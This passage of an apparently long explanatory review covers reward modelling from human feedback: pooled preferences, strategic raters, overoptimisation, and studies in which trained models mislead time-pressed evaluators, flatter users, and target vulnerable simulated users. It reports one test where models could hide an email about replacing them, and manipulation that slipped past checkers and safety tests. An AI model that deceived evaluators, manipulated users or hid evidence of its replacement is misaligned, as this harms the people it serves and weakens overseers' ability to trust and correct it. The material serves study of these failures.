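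The strictest reviewers also rejected some correct programs. This lowers productivity and helps hacks spread, because fewer correct programs are left to dilute them. Review multiplies R by the share of hacks the reviewer accepts, divided by the share of other passing programs it accepts. If R is 1.25 without review, that ratio has to be below 0.8 for hacks to die out. A reviewer that accepts 45% of hacks and 90% of other passing programs lowers R to 0.625, while one that accepts 45% of both leaves it at 1.25.

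## Rewards built from people who disagree

A stricter test could expose the coding agents' hacks because a program either solves its problem or doesn't. But people who judge a chat assistant's answers can disagree without anyone being wrong, as when one person wants a short answer and another wants detail. Developers usually pool everyone's judgements to train a single reward model, which has to reduce the disagreement to one score per answer.

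### What a single reward model learns

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, with hidden context, standard training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. This is equivalent to a well-known voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

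The Borda winner can differ from the majority's favourite. Suppose five people compare three answers, X, Y and Z. Three prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and the other two prefer Y to Z and Z to X.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

X is the first choice of three people out of five, so it beats every other answer head to head, but Y has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices puts Y's score about 0.3 above X's. The reward model predicts that people will prefer Y to X 58% of the time, but only 40% of them do. The formula gives each answer a single score that has to fit all the comparisons, and Y's unanimous wins over Z raise its score.

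Y may well be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank X last. But Y wins only because Z was in the comparison. If the raters had seen only X and Y, X would have scored higher. Whoever selects the answers for comparison can therefore change which one comes first without changing anybody's opinion. (The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model that can assign any scores, which real training only approximates.)

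With only two answers, the Borda count is a plain majority vote, and a minority with a lot at stake can lose to a majority that hardly cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chat assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The average benefit rises by 3.2 points, but the answer that mentions the grant loses four comparisons out of five, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out.

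Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, because a choice doesn't show how much the rater cares. The ranking is correct if raters' disagreement is random and equally spread for every answer. Advice about the Pell Grant breaks this condition because users differ far more about it than about most other advice.

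Their method gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, so an answer that divides people looks different from one that everyone finds mediocre. They tested it on a dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels for which were which. They then used prompts designed to trick chat assistants into harmful answers, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

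A standard reward model did so for 25.1% of the prompts. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, the rate fell to 20.3% with one version of the method and 13.4% with the other. Accuracy at judging helpfulness also fell, from 68.2% to 66.4% and 66.2%. Without this scoring rule, both versions did worse than the standard model on the harmful prompts, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The researchers tested only the reward models, not assistants trained on them.

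### Raising the approval of the least satisfied group

Using the bottom of the range resembles the max-min rule, because an answer scores well only if nearly every point of view accepts it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the rule directly to groups of raters. They begin with a theorem about what a group loses when developers train a language model on one reward for everyone. They measure this loss against a model trained for that group alone, and show that it is at least

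constant × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how far its preferences are from those of the others. With two groups of 80% and 20%, the guaranteed minimum loss is four times as large for the smaller group.

What they call an impossibility result applies to any reward, not just pooled ones. If two groups want different things, no single language model can be the best possible one for both. A different reward can only change how the shortfall is divided between them.

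Their method doesn't require raters to say which group they belong to. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most probable.
3. It refits each reward model to the choices of its own raters, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
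4. It calculates the average reward that the language model earns from each group's reward model and finds the lowest.
5. It adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and returns to step 4.

Step 4 compares scores between groups, which is hard to justify because training a reward model on comparisons doesn't fix the zero point of its scores. If one group's scores all happened to be a hundred points higher, the algorithm would never count that group as the least satisfied. The printed algorithm has no step that puts the groups' scores on a common scale.

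In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters preferred film reviews with a positive tone and 20% preferred short ones. With a single reward, the model learned to write positive but long reviews. With the max-min reward, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because neither group cared about the trait the other preferred.

A larger test used a model with seven billion parameters and three pairs of groups with different tastes, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. In the first pair, when one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices correctly only 42% of the time, worse than chance. When the groups were equal in size, accuracy for the same group was 70%.

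Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original model, with GPT-4 as the judge. In each cell, the second figure is for the group that was smaller in the ten-to-one data:

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min reward | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
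| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The gains over the ten-to-one data are large, but the researchers seem to have trained the max-min model on equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The second group gained between 2 and 8 points over that row.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried ratios of two to one and six to one, which makes twelve comparisons with a single reward. The larger group did better under the max-min reward in nine of them and lost at most about one point in the other three. The test had only 50 prompts, so each prompt is worth about two points and a loss that small could be chance.

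The majority could lose much more where interests really conflict. Suppose one answer is worth 9 points to nine people and 2 to a tenth, while another is worth 3 to everyone. The max-min rule picks the second answer, so nine people lose 6 points each and one person gains 1.

### Statements written for a particular group

A reward model can also receive information about the person whose approval it predicts, so that it reflects differences between people. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) did this at DeepMind in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, using political questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The study involved 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion, and a language model with 70 billion parameters drafted statements that the group might agree on. The participants rated these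 statements on a seven-point scale.

The reward model receives the question, one person's opinion and a draft statement, and predicts how strongly that person would agree with the draft. To produce a statement for a new group, the language model writes 16 drafts and the reward model scores each one for each member. A welfare function then combines the members' scores for each draft, and the system returns the draft with the highest combined score.

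The system uses predicted approval only to choose among finished drafts, and the language model isn't trained by reinforcement learning to maximise it. This probably limits reward hacking, because the system can exploit a mistake in the reward model only if one of the 16 drafts happens to trigger it.

Participants preferred the model's best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, but the members had not written their opinions as compromises. In groups that disagreed at the start, at least one of the model's statements won everyone's agreement on 40.8% of the questions.

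People might have liked these statements simply because they were sensible and well written. To check, Bakker and colleagues left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group. The people left out agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the others did, but rated the statements' quality about the same. The statements therefore did reflect the opinions that went into them. The gap may be this small because some of those left out shared views with members whose opinions were included.

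The researchers also compared three welfare functions: the average, the Nash product and the minimum. They expected the statements chosen by each function to score highest on that function, but this didn't happen. The only clear difference was the opposite of what they predicted, as statements chosen for the highest average pleased the least satisfied member more than those chosen for the highest minimum.

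Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing drafts by average approval already helped dissenters a lot. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar for the choice of formula to matter. A designer who switches to a fairer formula can't assume that the output will change.

### The Habermas Machine

Several of the same researchers later built the Habermas Machine, which replaces the welfare function with an election. They named it after the philosopher whose ideas underlie much of deliberative democracy. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people, again in Britain.

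Groups of about five people consider a question without talking to each other. They write their opinions privately, rank several statements from the machine, write critiques of the winner and then rank a set of revised statements. Finally, they choose between the winning original statement and the winning revision.

To produce each statement, a language model writes 16 drafts. A smaller reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, uses each member's opinion and critique to predict how that member would rank them. The machine then combines the predicted rankings by the *Schulze method*, an election rule that picks the draft that beats every other head to head, if one exists. Among the five raters above, this method would pick X, while a single reward model trained on their choices would score Y higher. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when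 one model has written all of them.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups, choosing one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Those statements were longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

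Another 155 people, who weren't in the groups, judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative. According to the article's summary, they also rated the statements higher for perceived fairness. But the detailed results show no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarized the group's opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view.

Tessler and colleagues also measured the treatment of minorities in another way, and on this measure the machine did not produce a tyranny of the majority. They used a language tool to place every opinion and statement on a line from agreement to disagreement, then estimated how much weight each statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. Minority members' critiques seem to have moved the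 text towards their views, and participants in general preferred the revised statements, by 64% to 68%.

The participants' own views nevertheless moved towards the majority on average. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The gap between the two sides' shares of a group widened by about eight percentage points, which the researchers count as greater agreement. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change.

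People change their minds during a discussion, which complicates the use of their approval as a reward. A system trained on approval at the end of the discussion could score well by shifting people's views towards its statement rather than by writing a statement that fits their views. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that groups that saw more majority-leaning statements didn't shift further towards the majority. They also found no evidence that the language model's own leanings explained the shifts.

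### Critics of machine mediation

MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* (2025) summarises a letter to *Science* in which the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method, and so thought it more objective than it is. Participants did know that an algorithm had written the statements. An experiment that put different labels on the same statements would show how much this knowledge mattered.

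Another worry is that the machine steers people. *Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that simply presenting people with the consensus statement from DeepMind's earlier system could amount to "leading the witness". Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who only write to a machine miss non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships, but they think the machine makes up for this with speed, low cost and less social pressure. They consider it incomplete because it can't check facts, and they want any real use to be part of a larger process with carefully selected participants.

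The human mediators received training but weren't professionals. *Habermas Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that they came from the same pool as the other participants, and incorrectly calls them untrained. The post adds that they increased agreement within groups about as much as the machine did. Tessler and colleagues report something similar for the rounds that the human mediators won, and suggest that mediation may bring people together whoever does it. They present the machine's main advantage as being able to mediate quickly and for many people.

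The fairness of the simulated election also depends on the predictions that go into it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the Habermas Machine, points out that a reward model may misjudge people who have trouble expressing their views or who write in non-standard English. Each member has one vote, but the model may predict some members' votes less accurately than others'. In the experiments, participants could partly correct such errors by ranking the statements themselves.

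### How raters can exploit the reward

The discussion so far assumes that raters report their preferences honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, so raters who want to influence a reward model have the same incentive.

In the example with five raters, Y comes first if everyone answers honestly. The three raters who like X best can change this by claiming to prefer Z to Y, although they think Z is the worst answer. If only one does this, X and Y tie with Borda counts of 60%. If two do it, Y falls to 50% and X wins, so these raters have a reason to coordinate.

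If all three misreport, the other two raters are left with X, which they like least. They can respond by claiming to prefer Z to Y as well. Z then wins every comparison with Y, and the Borda counts become 70% for Z, 60% for X and 20% for Y. The reward model has correctly learned what the raters reported, but it now scores Z highest. All five are worse off than if everyone had been honest, because they all actually prefer Y to Z.

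Numerical ratings make exaggeration easier still. Suppose five people say how many words an answer should have, and they honestly want 100, 100, 150, 200 and 400. The average is 190. If the last person claims to want 1,000, the average rises to 310, which is closer to the 400 that person wants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* makes the same point about welfare functions, which add up strengths of feeling, and describes it as a drawback of the earlier consensus system. People can't exaggerate how strongly they feel in a ranking, because it records only the order of their preferences.

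The median also stops this kind of exaggeration. In the example, the median is 150 words whether the last person asks for 400 or 1,000, and nobody can move it closer to what they want by lying. But it ignores how strongly people really feel. If three people want 100 words and two really need 1,000, the median is 100.

When people choose between three or more options that don't lie along a line, there is no fully satisfactory defence against people misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule doesn't use chance, can select any of the options and never rewards misreporting, then one voter always decides the result. The lottery in the Democratic AI experiment avoided this problem because it involved chance and had only two options.

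### What a strategyproof method guarantees

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a formal version of resistance to misreporting for systems trained on human comparisons. Let Jᵢ be the value of the trained policy according to rater i's true preferences. A training method is *strategyproof* if, for every rater i and whatever data the others supply,

average Jᵢ when i reports honestly ≥ average Jᵢ when i misreports

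A weaker version, *ε-strategyproofness*, allows a rater to gain at most ε by misreporting. A designer might accept this in return for a method that makes better use of honest feedback.

The guarantee applies to averages over the randomness in people's choices, so it covers a rater who answers throughout as if they had different preferences, but not one who looks at their honest answers afterwards and flips a few. It also applies to only one rater at a time, with everyone else's data held fixed, so it doesn't cover two people who agree to misreport together, like the supporters of X, or one person with several accounts.

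Strategyproofness also does not guarantee that the trained policy is good. A method that ignored all feedback would be strategyproof, because misreporting would have no effect. A useful method therefore also needs a guarantee that it serves people well when they report honestly. The examples of the median and of voting rules show how these two aims can conflict.

How much protection a system needs depends on who rates it. Paid annotators may never use the product they help train, so they have little reason to coordinate. Members of a citizens' assembly have more reason to, because they have to live with its decisions. Tessler and colleagues therefore say that the Habermas Machine can be used fairly only if participants contribute in good faith.

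### When the voters are learning agents

Strategic voting doesn't always leave people worse off. In *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting*, Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras (2025) trained the voters instead of the system that serves them. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The researchers simulated two real votes, one in Aarau, Switzerland, with 1,703 voters and 33 projects, and one in Toulouse, France, with 1,494 voters and 30 projects. Each voter was a separate learning agent with tokens to distribute among the projects (10 in Aarau, 7 in Toulouse).

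An agent receives reward only from winning projects that it voted for and that serve causes it favours, such as public transport or the environment. For each of these projects, the reward is

log(cost) × (shared causes / voter's causes) × (shared causes / project's causes) × (share of the agent's tokens)

The agents' reward has no term for fairness or for other voters. They repeated the same election hundreds of times and learned which ballots led to higher rewards.

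The researchers ran the elections under two counting rules. The *greedy* rule funds the most popular projects that fit the budget. *Equal shares* gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. Under equal shares in Aarau, the average real voter supported 16.9% of the winning projects, while the average trained agent supported 31.1%. The Gini coefficient of this share fell from 0.33 to 0.11. In both real elections, at least one voter supported no winning project. After training, this was still true only in Aarau under the greedy rule.

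The agents achieved this by shifting tokens to cheaper projects, which Adams and colleagues describe as a route to fair compromise. The reward formula may explain much of the shift, because its logarithm makes a project that costs 10,000 francs worth only a third more to an agent than an equally suitable one that costs 1,000. The agent should therefore vote for the cheaper project unless the more expensive one is at least three quarters as likely to win. An agent that valued projects in proportion to their cost would compromise much less readily.

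Spending on the projects each voter had supported didn't always rise. In Toulouse, it fell from 667 to 502 euros per voter under equal shares and from 669 to 567 under the greedy rule. For Aarau under equal shares, the researchers report a rise from 28.8 to 31.2 francs, but the budget of 50,000 francs allows only 29.4 per voter, so at least the 31.2 figure must be wrong.

These agents gained from adjusting their votes to each other, whereas the five raters ended up with an answer they all considered worse than Y. One difference is that a budget can fund many projects, so a voter who gives up on a favourite can still win something else. The agents also rehearsed hundreds of times, which real voters never get to do.

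Adams and colleagues had no direct record of what the residents cared about, so they assumed that each person favoured every cause served by the projects they had voted for. They admit this assumption is crude. If some residents of Aarau or Toulouse voted strategically, the simulation treated those votes as sincere and rewarded the agents accordingly.

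## Chat models trained on user and audience approval

The people who rate a chat assistant can agree and still all be wrong. They judge an answer by what they can see of it, and an answer can look correct or feel supportive without being accurate or helpful. A model trained on their approval is therefore rewarded for how good its answers seem.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which presented the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes an early example. A robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it appeared to be holding the object in the video clips that people compared.

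The reward model was arguably right in this case, because it was trained to predict what people would approve of, and they did approve. They couldn't judge depth from the camera's angle, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make distances visible.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a failure of the reward model itself. In the video game Pong, they replaced the human raters with a program that had access to the true score. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helps with this kind of error because the reward model is updated on the agent's latest behaviour. It would not have helped with the hand, since people who couldn't see depth would have kept approving.

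### Over-optimising a reward model

When a model trains against predicted approval for too long, predicted approval keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its score, the *gold* reward, as true quality. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models.

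They then optimised language models against the small reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model generates n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

The researchers measured how far each policy had moved from the original by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward closely followed these curves:

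best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how much true quality the optimisation gains at first, and β how quickly that gain wears off. Both can depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

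| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's score would rise with each row of this table, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose the last row. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on up to 60,000 answers, so the evidence for it isn't limited to the data used to select it.

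Random errors in the reward model can't fully explain the fall. Under simple assumptions, such errors make the true gain smaller than the predicted one, but both still rise together. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were nearly always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself. The language model then writes longer and longer answers, even after the extra length stops helping.

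More comparisons and larger reward models both led to better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The usual penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise true quality at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. If the developer splits training into k rounds and collects new comparisons for each, their formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

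*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curve to methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. It reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Overoptimization therefore still occurs without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

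Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable result depends on the amount of data. They prove, in a simplified model of the problem, that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread in true quality between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer with few comparisons gains nothing by letting the model drift further, and one who allows little drift gains nothing from more comparisons.

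Because of the logarithm, the gain rises very slowly with extra data. If it grows in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by about 41%, and doubling it would take a trillion. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gain. For the smallest reward model, however, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, and extra data would be considerably more valuable under that formula.

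This study, too, used a large reward model in place of people. Such experiments show how a reward model departs from its labels, but if the labels themselves favour flattery, flattery counts as quality. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work and cite the robot hand as an example of what their work leaves out.

### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real people on tasks with known answers. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. The researchers trained seven-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and compared their answers before and after.

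For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments on the same kind of task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with a couple of simple tests, so they gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

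Thirty-five people recruited online evaluated answers to the questions, and 10 students with programming experience evaluated the programs. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
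| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance at choosing between the two options.

On the questions, the models learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with coherent but false arguments. On the programs, they made fewer of the common errors people look for, and they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests while failing the full set. That last result is less surprising, because the reward imitated this weakness in the evaluators' testing. The question-answering results are stronger evidence, since neither reward model used for them was built to be misleading.

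The evaluators worked under time limits. With an hour per question, they might have caught most of these errors, and the answer key came from people without a time limit. But developers need many judgements, so quick ones are attractive. A method that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance at detecting errors in these models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

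Companies can also collect approval from a chat assistant's users, who give it for free and in huge amounts by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it. Many people were using GPT-4o in ChatGPT at the time, and the update had made it *sycophantic*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, especially through flattery and agreement.

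OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter one, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) goes into the training. It says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

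OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

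Giving user feedback more weight can favor flattery even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and feedback 0.2, the candid answer has the higher total, 7.2 to 6.6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer does, 7.2 to 6.4.

Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

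The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also one of the new training signals. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a more flattering model does better in both training and the trial.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company knew something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

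The company promised several changes:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or its personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its experts' impressions.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before the general release.
- It would revise how it collects and uses feedback, to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.
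- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI wrote both accounts and gave no figures for the weight of each signal or for how sycophantic the model became. It calls its explanation an early assessment and lists user feedback as one of several likely causes. The episode is therefore good evidence that a popular model can pass such checks while being sycophantic, but weaker evidence that user feedback caused the sycophancy.

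### Finding the users who can be manipulated

An experiment can isolate the effect of user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on nothing but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round, the current model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings. They used four settings:

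| Setting | What won good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Help with a booking | Hiding that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who tried the risky thing and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
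| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The model started with safety training and behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

Not everyone would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the conversations about personal problems into two types. Background details suggested that some were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were of the gullible type, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else.

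The small share of vulnerable users offers little protection because the model can treat them differently from everyone else. If 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, encouraging everyone would please those 20 and annoy the other 980, but encouraging only the 20 gains their approval without losing anyone else's. The small share also makes the problem easier to miss, since a developer who reads 100 conversations at random has a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

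The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When the researchers asked the models to reason in a private scratchpad, the reasoning tended to justify whatever the training had rewarded, even though the training hadn't involved any written reasoning. A developer who checked that reasoning for manipulation could easily be falsely reassured.

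Williams and colleagues wrote the rules that determined simulated users' ratings, so the study can't show how many real users would reward such answers. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. The study does show that a model can learn through training to exploit a weakness that few people have, provided those people reveal it in what they write.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic models

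The trial before the GPT-4o update suggests that users don't dislike flattery, so their feedback may not correct it. However, the company reports only that people seemed to like the model. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the question more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

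A thumbs-up from these participants would have been a sincere report of what they liked. But like the neighbours who voted to spend their fund at once, they approved of something that was not in their interest. Here, the answers they approved of also affected the other party to the conflict.

Models may cater to whoever scores them without flattering anyone. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2026), a model could pick a wrong answer that it knew a grader would reward. This was among the strongest temptations in the study. In another test, a model could hide an email that suggested replacing it with a better assistant. Across all eight settings, Grok 4 exploited the scoring most often and two Claude models least. Giving models more room to reason made exploitation slightly more common on average, so extra reasoning doesn't reliably lead a model to reconsider.

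Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised such behaviour by 43% on average in settings without programming and by 301% in settings with it. The researchers suggest that the gap may exist because much of that training uses programming tasks. If so, it could narrow as developers train models on a wider range of work.

### Simulated customers, voters and followers

A seller or politician needs the approval of an audience that is also listening to competitors. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. The models became more successful and less honest:

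| Setting | Success | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. The title refers to Moloch, a common name for competition that pushes everyone towards a result nobody wanted.

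The percentages are relative increases, so they don't measure how common the behaviour was. An increase of 188.6% could mean a rise from 1% of posts to 2.9%, or from 10% to 28.9%. The audiences were also simulated, and real customers might not catch the same false claims.

In the investment game, the planner could win votes only by changing what players were paid, and the players experienced the result before they voted. A model that writes campaign speeches wins votes before anybody experiences its policies, so it can win them by changing what voters believe. A false promise doesn't lower its reward unless the reward also depends on what happens later.

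### Waiting for a better-informed judgement

One remedy is to ask for approval when people know more. The white lines gave the people judging the robot hand more information. In the booking example, a user who rated the assistant after arriving at the airport would give a very different rating from one who had just read that the booking had succeeded.

If developers wait to ask for ratings, most users won't come back to rate an old conversation, and those who do may not be typical. After a month, it is also hard to tell which of many answers helped or hurt. Giving evaluators more time likewise produces better but fewer comparisons. The work of Aouad and colleagues suggests that developers lose little by collecting somewhat fewer comparisons, because the gain grows so slowly with their number. Fewer, better comparisons may therefore often be the better choice. Their experiments don't test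 this, since they varied the number of comparisons and the amount of random noise but not whether the raters were systematically fooled.

OpenAI plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but a person who has come to depend on a flattering assistant may be satisfied with it for years. The participants' wish to use the sycophantic model again suggests this. Rewarding a model for satisfaction much later also creates an incentive to influence the user in the meantime. In the advice setting, the model learned to push users towards a risky choice because a good experience raised their ratings later in the conversation.

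A second language model can also check the conversations and remove bad ones from the training data. Williams and colleagues found that this helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation that the checker didn't catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give a developer a false sense of security.

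Instructions given after training have limits too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to exploit particular features of a task, or let them give up when they couldn't complete it. These instructions substantially reduced the exploitation but didn't end it.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A developer can also train several reward models on different samples of the data and distrust any answer for which their scores differ widely. Suppose three reward models give an ordinary answer scores of 5, 6 and 6 and a strange one 3, 3 and 13. The strange answer has the higher average, 6.3 against 5.7, but if the developer uses each answer's lowest score, the ordinary answer ranks higher, 5 against 3.

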